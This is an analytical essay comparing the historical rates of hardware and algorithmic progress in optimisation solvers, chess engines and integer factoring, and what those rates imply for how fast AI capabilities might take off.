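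Two earlier studies of CPLEX differ even more. Both compared the versions from 1991 and 2007 on nearly the same collection of about 1,800 mixed-integer problems. Bixby multiplied together the gains from each version to the next and got a factor of 29,530. The other study, which Koch and colleagues cite, compared the first and last versions directly and got 67.9. The direct comparison probably gave a lower figure because the 1991 version could solve only 15 percent of the problems before time ran out, which cut off most of the largest gains. Software speed doubled every 13 months by the first figure, much faster than hardware, but every 32 months by the second, much slower than hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites the 13-month rate as the fastest measured progress its authors knew of in any related field. The best-known case of software improving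 faster than hardware therefore depends partly on how the gains were averaged.

The hardware figure is no more certain. A factor of 20 in two decades is low because it measures how fast a single processor core runs one program, whereas much of the hardware progress after 2001 came from parallel processors, which most solvers could make little use of. In slides about the same study, Koch and colleagues estimated that the computing power of the fastest supercomputer of 2002 had become about 2,000 times cheaper. Mixed-integer software made a third more doublings than hardware if hardware is measured by the speed of one core, but only half as many if it is measured by the price of computation.

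Faster hardware would also not have replaced the new software. Only 14 problems took the old solvers between two hours and a day, so a computer twelve times faster would have let them solve very few more within two hours. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the total speed-up of mixed-integer solvers since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold, and attributes it to many small improvements in algorithms and hardware.

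### Old programs on new machines

Another way to compare hardware and software progress is to run new software on an old computer and old software on a new one. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this for satisfiability solvers in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They ran three solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a computer from 1999, and three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019. Each solver tried the same 200 problems, with 15 minutes per problem. The new solvers on the old computer solved 77, 98 and 106 problems, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 71, 76 and 93. Each group solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one of its three solvers solved.

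This is probably the clearest evidence that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, although the researchers chose problems that were neither too hard for the old solvers nor too easy for the new ones. The choice of solver also mattered a lot. The winner of the 2019 competition did worst of the three new solvers on the old machine, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that its design relied too heavily on modern hardware. Pairing new solvers with the new computer raised the average to 191, so each kind of progress helped more when combined with the other.

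*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of the chess program Stockfish. The old version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the new one. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times faster. Software efficiency therefore doubled five times while hardware speed doubled about three times. An eightfold increase in computing power closed 30 to 50 percent of the Elo gap between the two versions, depending on which ratings Hippke used to measure the gap. The experiment covered only games of 30 seconds or less, but it is more direct than Grace's method of subtraction, and both found that software contributed about half of the improvement or somewhat more.

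In another experiment, reported in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke limited a later version of Stockfish to the computing power of an ordinary 1997 desktop computer. Its rating fell from about 3,400 to about 3,000, still higher than that of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. IBM used a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat Kasparov in 1997. With modern software, a home computer would have been enough, so chess had a hardware overhang of about ten years that nobody could use at the time.

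Some of this gain may be due to hardware. Christiano pointed out that modern chess programs contain knowledge that came from huge numbers of games played on large computers. Separating hardware from software is even harder in Go. A commenter on his post noted that KataGo, a neural-network Go program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while barely searching ahead, and that older programs could not reach this level even on large clusters. By Christiano's second test, the software gain is too large to measure. But nobody could have trained the network on the hardware of 20 years earlier, so one could just as well credit the new chips.

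### What happens to a typical algorithm

All of these domains had competitions or paying customers, and their improvement gave people a reason to study them. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid this selection bias by collecting every problem considered important enough to discuss in any of 57 textbooks. They found 113 families of algorithms, each a set of different ways to solve the same problem, and traced the improvements through more than 1,100 papers. They counted an improvement only if it reduced how fast the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem, as when n² falls to n log n.

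About half of the families had hardly improved at all. At the other extreme, 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, usually because the first known method needed exponentially many steps and a later one did not. No faster computer could have achieved the same. The results for the rest depended strongly on the size of the problem:

| Size of problem (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement of the median family per year |
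|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

In the median algorithm family, algorithms improved faster than hardware only once problems reached about a trillion items. Sherry and Thompson also found that progress within any one family came in large steps separated by long periods without any. This is compatible with Grace's smooth curves, which mostly describe whole programs or large collections of problems, where many separate jumps average out. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* gives the same explanation for the steady progress of mixed-integer solvers.

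The study corrects the idea that algorithms in general keep pace with hardware, but it is also biased. It leaves out approximate methods, as well as practical tricks that make a program faster without changing how its worst-case running time grows. Those tricks make up much of the progress in optimisation and chess. Some algorithm families had also reached the mathematical optimum early, so further research could not have improved them. AI systems rely mostly on approximate methods, and companies spend enormous sums improving them, so heavily studied fields like optimisation may be a better guide to AI than the median textbook problem.

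### How similar are the rates?

This table shows the direct comparisons of hardware and software progress. The last column divides the number of software doublings by the number of hardware doublings, so 1 means equal rates.

| Domain | Period | Hardware gain | Software gain | Ratio of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic models, cited by Grace | 1970–1995 | 1,000 | 10 million | 2.3 |
| One production-planning problem | 1988–2003 | 1,000 | 43,000 | 1.5 |
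| Linear programs, Bixby's 2002 study | 1987–2001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Linear programs, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 20 | 9 | 0.7 |
| Mixed-integer programs, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 20 | 50 | 1.3 |
| Chess, Hippke | 2013–2021 | 8 | 32 | 1.7 |

The two examples that people chose to show off algorithms have ratios of 2.3 and 1.5, and the broader tests range from 0.7 to 1.7. So the claim that the rates are within a factor of two of each other holds up fairly well in fields where many people worked hard on a practical problem for a long time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) similarly concludes from earlier studies that algorithmic progress has been on a par with hardware progress overall, though some fields improved rapidly and others stagnated.

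The evidence is biased in both directions. Studying fields that have improved and tuning programs to the standard tests make software look better, while leaving out problems that the old programs could not solve makes it look worse. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out, but a factor of two in the exponent leaves room for a lot of error. The table counts results as rough parity even when hardware gained about twice as much as software, as in the linear programs that Koch and colleagues tested, or when software gained four times as much as hardware, as in Hippke's chess test.

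The similar rates are also averages over many years. Linear programming software kept pace with hardware in the 1990s and then fell behind. Several textbook problems went from hopeless to easy because of a single idea. Similar long-run rates are therefore weak evidence against a sudden gain in any particular kind of software, including AI.

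## What does the history of factoring algorithms show?

Factoring a number means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give it. Anyone can factor 611 into 13 and 47 with pencil and paper, but factoring a number with hundreds of digits can take thousands of computers months. Checking the answer takes only one multiplication, so claimed records are easy to verify.

People keep careful track of these records because RSA, the encryption system that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977, depends on factoring being hard. Each user publishes a large number made from two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read that user's messages. In 1991 the company they had founded published a list of such numbers and offered cash prizes for factoring them. Researchers have therefore been attacking the same targets for 35 years. (The names are confusing, as Cook points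 out in *New RSA number factored*, because the figure after "RSA" sometimes counts decimal digits and sometimes bits. RSA-768 is smaller than RSA-260.)

Grace included factoring in her survey but could not tell how much of the progress came from hardware. We can estimate this roughly from the mathematics of the factoring methods.

### From trial division to the number field sieve

Trial division, the method taught in school, divides the number N by 2, 3, 5 and so on, up to the square root of N. Every two extra digits in N multiply the work by ten. A 129-digit number could take about 10^64 divisions, more than any conceivable computer could finish.

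The methods that later set the records look for two squares, a² and b², that leave the same remainder when divided by N. N then divides a² − b², which equals (a − b)(a + b), so there is a good chance that N shares a factor with a − b. Computers can find the common factor of two huge numbers very quickly, so the hard part is finding a and b.

In a talk, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2004) uses the method to factor 611. Since 625 is 611 + 14, the product 14 × 625 leaves the same remainder as 14 × 14 when divided by 611. Likewise, 64 × 675 matches 64 × 64, and 75 × 686 matches 75 × 75. These six numbers have no prime factors larger than 7, and every prime appears an even number of times in their product, so the product is a perfect square, 4,410,000². It leaves the same remainder as (14 × 64 × 75)², or 67,200². The difference between 4,410,000 and 67,200 is 4,342,800, which shares the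 factor 47 with 611.

For a larger N, the computer has to collect a huge number of these lines, called relations, and then work out which of them to multiply together. Most of the effort goes into finding numbers that have only small prime factors. Small numbers are much more likely to qualify than large ones, so a method is fast if its candidates are small or if it can test them quickly.

The continued fraction method, which led the field in the 1970s, produces candidates about as large as the square root of N, but the computer has to test each one separately. Carl Pomerance's quadratic sieve, from 1981, uses slightly larger candidates that follow a regular pattern. If one of them is divisible by 7, so is the one seven places further on, so the computer can mark all the multiples of 7 in a single pass. The number field sieve, which John Pollard proposed in 1988 and others extended to all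 numbers, does part of the calculation in a larger number system. Its candidates are much smaller when N is very large, but each one is more complicated to process.

In the running times below, x is the natural logarithm of N, or about 2.3 times the number of digits in N, and exp means e raised to the power in brackets.

| Method | Approximate number of steps |
|---|---|
| Trial division | √N |
| Continued fractions | exp(√(2x ln x)) |
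| Quadratic sieve | exp(√(x ln x)) |
| Number field sieve | exp(1.923 × x^(1/3) × (ln x)^(2/3)) |

The last three formulas describe how the work grows, but they omit lower-order terms that can greatly change the actual running time. A reader of the AI Impacts page on factoring timed the quadratic sieve on a single processor core. It took 26 seconds to factor a 70-digit number and 192 seconds to factor an 80-digit one, about seven times longer. With trial division, adding ten digits would have multiplied the time by 100,000.

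For decades the formula for the number field sieve also depended on unproven assumptions. In November 2026 Google Research published AI-generated papers that proved the formula without those assumptions. The proofs didn't make factoring any faster, as the security executive Charles Guillemet pointed out in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026).

### RSA-129

In 1977 Martin Gardner introduced RSA to the readers of *Scientific American* and challenged them to factor a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129. According to the column, factoring a number of roughly this size would take an estimated 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994 a team announced the factors, which it had found by running the quadratic sieve over eight months on some 1,600 computers lent by about 600 volunteers.

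*The Curve of Capability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that each doubling of resources tends to produce the same gain in ability, so an AI should not suddenly race ahead. A commenter objected that better algorithms often help far more than faster machines. By the commenter's account, the original estimate for factoring RSA-129 was about 10^15 years, and even with steady hardware progress it should have taken hundreds of years, but new algorithms made it possible within a few. The commenter argued that an AI that was very good at mathematics might find many such algorithms and take off.

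Some of this is exaggerated. Fifty doublings in computer speed would cut 10^15 years to about one, and at 18 months per doubling they would take 75 years, not hundreds. The actual wait was still much shorter, at 17 years.

The bigger problem is that the estimate was already far too high in 1977. In their 1978 paper on the system, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman gave a running time of exp(√(x ln x)) for the fastest method they knew, which was due to Richard Schroeppel. This is the same formula as for the quadratic sieve in the table. At a million steps a second, it gives about 23,000 years for 129 digits, which is less than a trillionth of Gardner's figure even without any later improvement in algorithms or machines.

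The 1994 computation took about 5,000 MIPS-years, so a machine executing a million instructions a second would have needed 5,000 years. Compared with the 1978 formula, the software had improved by a factor of less than five, though a "step" and an instruction are not quite the same. The rest of the speedup came from the volunteers' computers, which together worked about 7,500 times as fast as the machine in the 1978 calculation, mostly because there were so many of them.

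This understates the algorithms' contribution, because nobody in 1978 had a working program that came close to the speed the formula predicted. By 1980, people could routinely factor 50-digit numbers with the continued fraction method. Judging by the leading terms of their running times, the quadratic sieve is about 25 million times faster than that method at 129 digits, although the true advantage was probably smaller. Hardware accounts for most of the progress if we start from the best formula of the time, but algorithms account for a much larger share if we start from the best working program. Either way, RSA-129 is good evidence that better software can make a hopeless problem solvable, but poor evidence for a sudden leap, since the improvement took 17 years.

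### When does a better algorithm pay?

The number field sieve already existed in 1994, but the RSA-129 team didn't use it. The formulas suggest why. For 129 digits, x is about 297. The exponent is 41.12 for the quadratic sieve and 40.91 for the number field sieve, a difference of 0.21, and e^0.21 is only about 1.2. For 270 digits, the exponents are 63.24 and 56.77, which makes the number field sieve about 650 times faster. The same calculation for other sizes gives these results:

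| Digits in N | Speed of the number field sieve relative to the quadratic sieve |
|---|---|
| 50 | 21 times slower |
| 100 | 3 times slower |
| 129 | 1.2 times faster |
| 155 | 4 times faster |
| 200 | 30 times faster |
| 270 | 650 times faster |
| 617 (RSA-2048, a common key size today) | 800 million times faster |

The quadratic sieve and the number field sieve break even at about 124 digits, but only if you ignore the lower-order terms, and real programs suggest a lower figure. In 1996 another team used the number field sieve to factor the 130-digit RSA-130 in a fraction of the computer time that RSA-129 had taken. Stamm-Wilbrandt factored the 100-digit RSA-100 on a modern desktop processor in 93 minutes with msieve, which normally uses the quadratic sieve for numbers of this size. CADO-NFS, which uses the number field sieve, took just under eight minutes but ran twelve threads at once,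 so the two programs used about the same amount of processor time. The true break-even point may therefore be closer to 100 digits, although the programs also differ in how well they are written.

The number field sieve is the better algorithm only for large numbers, so it is useful only once there is enough computing power to attack them. If somebody had invented it in 1980, when 50-digit numbers were the practical limit, it would have looked like a bad idea. Even in the early 1990s, according to a comment by Pomerance that Bernstein records, people did not know whether any version would be practical, except for numbers of a special form.

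An extreme example is the algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. It is the best algorithm for factoring and would factor even RSA-2048 quickly on a large quantum computer, but 32 years later no such computer exists. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, gives 21 as the largest number anyone has factored by running Shor's algorithm on quantum hardware.

The same pattern can also make a sudden jump more likely. Suppose nobody had thought of the number field sieve until 2009, when the record reached 232 digits. Going by the leading terms of the running-time estimates, factoring numbers of that size would have taken about 120 times less computation as soon as someone had written the program, and the computers already in use would have been a hardware overhang.

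### Did new algorithms produce jumps?

Grace found that the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades. AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* (2017), an updated version of her work, gives about 6 digits a year from 1988 to 2009 and 4.5 a year since 1970. The second average is lower partly because it includes the years from 2009 to 2017, when nobody broke the record. Adding the later records gives this history, in which the figures for 1970 and 1980 are Pomerance's estimates of what was feasible:

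| Period | Size of the record in digits | Main method | Digits gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | 20 to 50 | Continued fractions | 3 |
| 1980–1991 | 50 to 116 | Quadratic sieve | 6 |
| 1991–2009 | 116 to 232 | Quadratic sieve, then number field sieve | 6 |
| 2009–2020 | 232 to 250 | Number field sieve | 2 |
| 2020–2026 | 250 to 270 | Number field sieve on graphics chips | 3 |

Progress roughly doubled in speed during the decade of the quadratic sieve, possibly because the algorithm was better, though these early figures are rough. The number field sieve had no visible effect on the trend. Its first record, RSA-130, was one digit longer than the last record set with the quadratic sieve.

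The two largest steps between 1988 and 2009 were the 200-digit and 232-digit records, each equal to about five years of earlier progress. Both came long after the number field sieve had become the standard method, so a new algorithm can't explain them. The 232-digit step was large partly because the team was willing to spend almost two years on the sieving alone. Steps also tend to be large because people usually attack a number on the list of challenge numbers rather than one that is a digit longer than the last record.

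The computing power used to set a factoring record rose about ten-thousandfold between 1990 and 2010. According to the quadratic sieve formula, that increase alone would have moved the record from 116 digits to about 167. The record actually reached 232 digits, so better methods and better code account for the other 65, slightly more than half of the gain.

The gain can also be expressed as a speedup. With the quadratic sieve, factoring a 232-digit number takes about 240 million times as much work as factoring a 116-digit one. The computing power used grew only 10,000-fold, so the software must have become about 24,000 times more efficient. Software efficiency therefore doubled between 14 and 15 times, while the computing power used doubled about 13 times. AI Impacts estimates that the price of computation fell faster than either of these grew, by a factor of about 100,000, or nearly 17 doublings.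 By either measure of hardware, factoring fits Hanson's claim of similar rates well. This calculation is rough because it relies on the leading terms of the running-time formula over a wide range of sizes.

By the same leading terms, switching to the number field sieve accounts for only about 120 of the 24,000. The rest probably came from many smaller improvements and from whatever the formulas leave out. Bernstein gives several examples. Sieving is fast only while the data fit into the small, quick memory next to the processor, so good programs sieve with the smaller primes, discard most candidates, and use a different test on the rest. The best balance between sieving and the other test depends on how the computer's memory works, so a change in hardware can change which program is best. In 2004 Bernstein considered a new way of testing many candidates at once the biggest news in years for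 factoring on ordinary computers. Its inventors had put it in a paper about a different problem and had not mentioned that it saved time.

After 2009 the record grew much more slowly because the teams had stopped increasing their computing power so quickly. The 232-digit number took almost 2,000 core-years (years of work by a single processor core). The 250-digit one took about 2,700, as Schneier (2020) reports in *RSA-250 Factored*. The difficulty of adding digits doesn't explain the slowdown, since with the number field sieve each further digit increases the work by a smaller percentage than the one before.

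By the formula, the 250-digit number was about six times as hard, so a core-year in 2020 accomplished about four and a half times as much as one in 2009. A reader's comment on *RSA-240 Factored* (Schneier, 2019) mentions an analysis that credited better algorithms with a threefold gain on the record just before the 250-digit number. If the same gain applied to the 250-digit number, faster cores contributed a factor of about 1.5. Software improved more than individual cores did in that decade, but the record still moved slowly without a large increase in the number of cores.

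### The records of September 2026

The 250-digit (829-bit) record stood for six and a half years. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with help from the company's AI, Claude, and published the factors in *RSA-896* (2026).

Lu used an existing algorithm, the number field sieve, and a heavily modified version of CADO-NFS, according to kjfriedo in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Cognition's AI agents, called Devin, helped rewrite the slowest parts for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which companies train AI. The computation found 8.3 billion different relations, while Bernstein's example with 611 needed three. It ran for about two weeks and used about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000.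 Lu estimated that sieving, by far the largest part of the work, had become about ten times cheaper than with the best methods previously known to the public.

Weis also used idle GPUs, as Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. His number was about 2.6 times as hard to factor as Lu's, according to the formula for the number field sieve. Anyone with the new software and two or three times as many spare chips as Lu could have factored it.

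Whether this counts as hardware or software progress depends on the comparison. The algorithm was more than 30 years old and the GPUs were already in data centres, so the new part was the code that made the algorithm run well on GPUs. In terms of effective compute, that is software progress. But the code would have been worth much less if companies hadn't already bought large numbers of powerful GPUs for AI.

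The quadratic sieve, an older factoring method, shows how much the chips alone can do. *cuda-mpqs*, a program that runs it entirely on GPUs, factors RSA-100 in 51 seconds on one data-centre chip. It has also factored the 155-digit RSA-155. Factoring that number set a record in 1999. According to *Integer factorization records*, it took the number field sieve, a large group of contributors working from January to August, and nine days on a Cray supercomputer for the final stages. RSA-155 is 512 bits long, and the newsletter TLDR (2026) reported that Matthew McPherrin factored two old keys of that length in 2026 on a desktop computer, in about 30 hours each.

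The September records look like a small hardware overhang. Better code made existing machines about ten times as useful for this one task, a gain that would have taken four years of falling hardware prices at the rate AI Impacts gives for 1990 to 2010. Specialists could presumably have written similar code earlier, but few people had both the skill and a reason to spend months on it. AI agents made that work much easier. If there are many such gaps between what chips can do and what programs get out of them, a more capable AI could close them quickly, without waiting for new hardware.

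But it could close each gap only once, and the effect on the record was modest. The two records added 20 digits, which would have taken about 12 years at the pace of 2009 to 2020 but only a little over three years at the earlier pace. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that RSA-2048 is still about 35 billion times as hard to factor as the 896-bit number.

AI has also begun to improve factoring attacks. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys, but that 2048-bit keys remain secure.

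A practical method for factoring large numbers in polynomial time could make years of hardware progress irrelevant in a day, because the work would grow only as a fixed power of the number of digits. In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had found such a method. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejected the rumour, according to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026), though he thought AI companies might hold other unpublished results in cryptography. Nobody has proved that a fast method for ordinary computers is impossible, so the smooth record of past progress doesn't rule one out.

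### A sudden gain with a floor

Matrix multiplication, a basic operation on tables of numbers, did improve suddenly in theory in 2026. The ordinary way to multiply two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and by 1990 others had reduced it to about 2.376. Over the next three decades it fell by less than 0.005. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. By Grace's measure, this was equal to about a thousand years of progress at the rate since 1990.

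Andreas Maier's article *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* reports that OpenAI released a proof in November that no method can have an exponent below 9/4. Many researchers had expected the true value to be 2. Within about two months, AI had produced the largest improvement in decades and shown that the exponent could not be lowered further.

The gain is smaller when counted in steps. For matrices with 10,000 rows, reducing the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 means about three times fewer steps, if nothing else changes. For a million rows, it's about five times fewer. Methods with exponents far below Strassen's have usually needed so much extra work per step that nobody uses them on matrices of realistic size, which is the same crossover problem as in factoring. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, so a practical version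 would matter for AI, but a lower exponent doesn't guarantee that a method will be practical.

For a takeoff, the limit on how far an algorithm can be improved matters as much as the size of any sudden improvement. An AI that is excellent at finding algorithms will reach this limit sooner on some problems, but it won't be able to go past it. Factoring has no known limit of this kind.

### From factoring to general intelligence

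Grace suggested that if algorithms reliably become twice as good every six months to five years, one might expect an intelligence explosion to take about that long. She also cautioned that past rates may be a poor guide, because progress could be faster once AI did the research, with more researchers who were more productive and probably had more money. The history of factoring shows what a small number of human specialists achieved. The events of September 2026 give some idea of how progress changes when programming labour becomes cheap, but two records in one month are a very small sample.

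Success in factoring is also unusually easy to measure, because everyone agrees on a single number. Grace warned that qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than others, because researchers try to improve what is measured. General intelligence consists of many abilities, some of which have no clear test. Overall progress should therefore be smoother than progress on any one problem, unless a better training method raises many abilities at once, a possibility that has no parallel in factoring.

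The LessWrong commenter who raised RSA-129 thought that a hard takeoff would most likely come from a practical solution to the NP-complete problems, whose answers are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A fast method for one would solve them all, and would help with tasks such as designing circuits. Another commenter replied that such a method would be extraordinarily surprising, but that an AI might not need one to take off. The reply seems right, because an AI can become much more useful with methods that usually work, whereas a factoring program has to find the exact answer.

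The history of factoring is better evidence about how algorithms and hardware interact than about how fast AI will improve. Researchers can calculate in advance how much a new factoring method will gain on numbers of a given size, and how much computing power it needs before it gains anything. AI researchers have no formula for predicting gains in intelligence, and they usually learn how much a new method helps by running it.

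## Why would hardware and software improve at similar rates, and would that rule out a hard takeoff?

In his 2013 post, Hanson found the similar rates odd because people make chips and algorithms in such different ways. Chips come from huge companies that do most of their research in-house and rely on enormous economies of scale, while algorithms come from many small groups that mostly work on their own specialized problems and copy what works from each other. Hardly any other widely useful product has improved as fast as either. He therefore suspected that hardware and software progress had a common cause, or that one was driving the other.

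Hanson considered four explanations for the similar rates. The first is that chips and algorithms are both digital, so people can reason about them formally, but many other digital technologies have improved much more slowly. The second is that engineers in both fields use software tools, but descriptions of their work rarely attribute much of the progress to better tools. The third is that better algorithms make each new generation of chips possible, but Hanson hadn't heard chip progress explained that way. He favoured the fourth, that better hardware leads to better algorithms.

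Hanson reached his theory by elimination and from general impressions, which is thin support for a theory with such large consequences. Hardware and software may also influence each other. Fichte and colleagues point out that programmers exploit new features of chips, while chip designers respond to the needs of new algorithms. But Hanson derived predictions from his theory, so we can check it against what has happened since.

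### How better hardware could lead to better software

In Hanson's original explanation, faster computers let researchers test more of their ideas. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) describes AI research the same way.

He soon added another possibility, that people already know better algorithms but can't use them yet. Some algorithms, like the number field sieve for factoring, have high overheads and are worth using only on large problems. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the progress in language models has also come from methods that help most at large scale.

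These two mechanisms would limit a takeoff differently. Suppose an AI company has enough chips for 1,000 experiments a month. If software progress depends on experiments, it continues without new chips, but AI researchers who think 30 times faster than people still get only 1,000 results a month. They can speed up progress only by choosing better experiments or learning more from each one. If software progress instead depends on larger computers making demanding algorithms worthwhile, it stops once the company has found the best algorithms for its current computers, until it gets larger ones.

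Even if hardware limits how good software can get, software may be far below that limit. The chess programs of 1997 were rated about 500 points below a modern version of Stockfish limited to the same hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that this version could have matched Kasparov even on a home computer from 1994, and that the improvement in software was equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. Better software could therefore have greatly improved computer chess without new chips, but programmers might not have been able to find the improvements with 1997 computers, because they test changes by playing huge numbers of games.

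Bixby made a similar comparison for mixed-integer programs, estimating that 2017 software on a 1991 computer would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a modern computer. But this estimate relies on his multiplied speedup factor of 29,530 for 1991 to 2007. If we use the factor of 67.9 from the direct comparison instead, the two combinations are about equally fast.

People in the same field knew about one idea long before they made much use of it. In 1957 Ralph Gomory described a method based on cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional answers but keep all the whole-number ones. Commercial programs made little use of such methods until 1998, when a new version of CPLEX combined several of them and became almost ten times faster. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) stresses that this gain did not depend on faster hardware.

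Faster hardware may still have helped programmers get the method working, but slow hardware probably wasn't the only obstacle. Cutting planes rely on a fast, stable program for solving linear programs, and according to Bixby, CPLEX didn't have a mature one until 1994. At least part of the 40-year delay seems to have been due to the lack of this other software.

### Coincidence, common causes and an even split

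Part of the coincidence may come from the choice of examples. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Grace suggested treating her estimates as optimistic, partly because people notice problems that are improving quickly. In Sherry and Thompson's textbook survey, about half of the algorithm families hardly improved, although researchers in every family had access to the same computers. So better hardware is not enough to produce better algorithms, though it could be necessary.

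Some third factor might also drive both kinds of progress, such as economic growth, the speed at which people learn and share results, or the time companies take to adopt new technology. The main objection is that these factors affect nearly every industry, and few industries have improved as fast as computing. A cause specific to computing would avoid this problem. For example, as computers became useful for more tasks, companies had more reason to pay for better chips and better programs. If that explains the similar rates, software could keep improving after hardware stalled, as long as companies kept paying programmers.

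Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, noticed a similar pattern outside computing. Performance usually improves because people use more resources and use them more efficiently, and Erdil found that each often accounts for about half of the gain. In computer vision, Erdil attributes 40 percent of the progress from 2012 to 2022 to better algorithms and 60 percent to more compute and data. In fast-growing economies, more capital, such as machines and buildings, and higher productivity often contribute about equally to growth in output per worker, though some estimates attribute 75 percent of China's growth to capital.

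Erdil proposed a model in which performance is the product of several factors, such as the amount of compute and the efficiency of the software. Each factor F grows at a rate of θF^(−β)I^λ, where I is the investment in it and θ is a constant. A larger β means that progress gets harder more quickly as F rises, and a larger λ means that extra investment helps more. In the model, people divide their budget so that an extra dollar brings the same gain whichever factor they spend it on.

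For F to grow at a steady rate, F^β must grow as fast as I^λ, so F grows λ/β times as fast as the investment. Two factors contribute equally if their returns to investment, λ/β, are the same. Similar returns would therefore explain similar growth rates in this model, but the model gives no reason for the returns to be similar, and Erdil knew of no good reason to expect it.

Erdil's model also counts all growth in resources, including higher spending, while Hanson compared software progress with the falling price of computation. Chess programmers have no say in how much the world invests in chips, so chess doesn't fit the model's assumption about dividing a budget. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* found that hardware's share of the improvement in chess depends on how many years apart the two programs are, because extra computing power brings smaller and smaller rating gains.

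If Erdil's model is right, the even split gives little reason to expect a soft takeoff. If compute simply accumulates with spending, its returns are 1, and an even split implies that software's returns are also about 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort makes software twice as efficient. If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, returns of 1 would be the border between progress that accelerates and progress that fades.

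### How have Hanson's predictions fared?

In 2013 Hanson pointed out that serial hardware, which performs one step after another, had recently begun to improve more slowly, while parallel hardware, which performs many steps at once, was still improving quickly. If hardware was the key to software progress, serial algorithms should also start to improve more slowly, while parallel algorithms should keep improving at their old pace. He also predicted that once parallel hardware progress slowed too, software progress as a whole would slow about as much as hardware progress. He expected parallel hardware progress to slow when the need to save power forced engineers to adopt reversible computing, which saves energy by not erasing information.

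The slowdown in serial hardware is a useful natural experiment because its cause had nothing to do with algorithms. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains that smaller transistors let chips run at higher clock speeds without using more power until around 2006, when the gains stopped, partly because very small transistors leak current. Clock speeds levelled off at around 4 GHz, and chip makers added more cores instead. By the early 2020s, some processors had over a hundred cores.

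Optimisation software is probably the best place to look for an effect, since Bixby and Koch and colleagues measured its progress separately from that of hardware. Their figures give these doubling times:

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a single processor core | 17 months (1987–2001) | 53 months (2001–2020) |
| Linear programming software | 17 months (1987–2001) | 72 months (2001–2020) |
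| Mixed-integer software, gains between versions multiplied | 13 months (1991–2007) | 18 months (2009–2017) |
| Mixed-integer software, old and new versions compared directly | 32 months (1991–2007) | 40 months (2001–2020) |

These figures come from different collections of problems, and the periods don't line up exactly with the change in hardware. Even so, linear programming software appears to have slowed even more than processors did, as Hanson's theory predicts. But the timing is a problem for the theory, because these programs became only 2.3 times faster on average from 1997 to 2001, doubling in speed about every 40 months, while processors were still improving rapidly. Many users had also come to see linear programming as a solved problem, which may have left less reason to work on it.

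Progress in mixed-integer software slowed much less. Without the tenfold gain in 1998, which came from old ideas, the doubling time for 1991 to 2007 is 17 months, almost the same as for the later period. The programs did begin to use several cores, but Koch and colleagues don't think this helped much. The best new methods reduce the number of cases a program has to examine, whereas extra cores let it examine more cases at the same time. Koch and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware and progress in algorithms no longer reinforced each other as they had in the past. Solvers still improved with every release, even though speed gains from hardware had mostly stopped.

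Satisfiability solvers, most of which run on a single core, also kept improving. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) ran winning solvers from 1992 to 2022 on the same type of 2016 processor. Newer solvers generally solved more problems in each of six test sets, with noticeable jumps well after clock speeds had stalled. The researchers acknowledge that they had an interest in finding progress, since they had all entered or organised the competitions these solvers won. They included too few solvers from the 1990s to establish whether progress had slowed.

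Recent work on linear programming supports the parallel half of the prediction. As far as Koch and colleagues knew, none of the leading solvers used GPUs in 2020. *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019), a talk updated in March 2026, compares solvers on 65 linear programming problems. A method called PDLP averaged 421 seconds on an ordinary processor, while a GPU version averaged 47, which makes PDLP a good example of an algorithm that became competitive only with the right hardware. But GPU solvers have only a small lead so far. The best one averaged 21 seconds, compared with 25 for the best solver on an ordinary processor, and only the ordinary processor solved all 65 problems.

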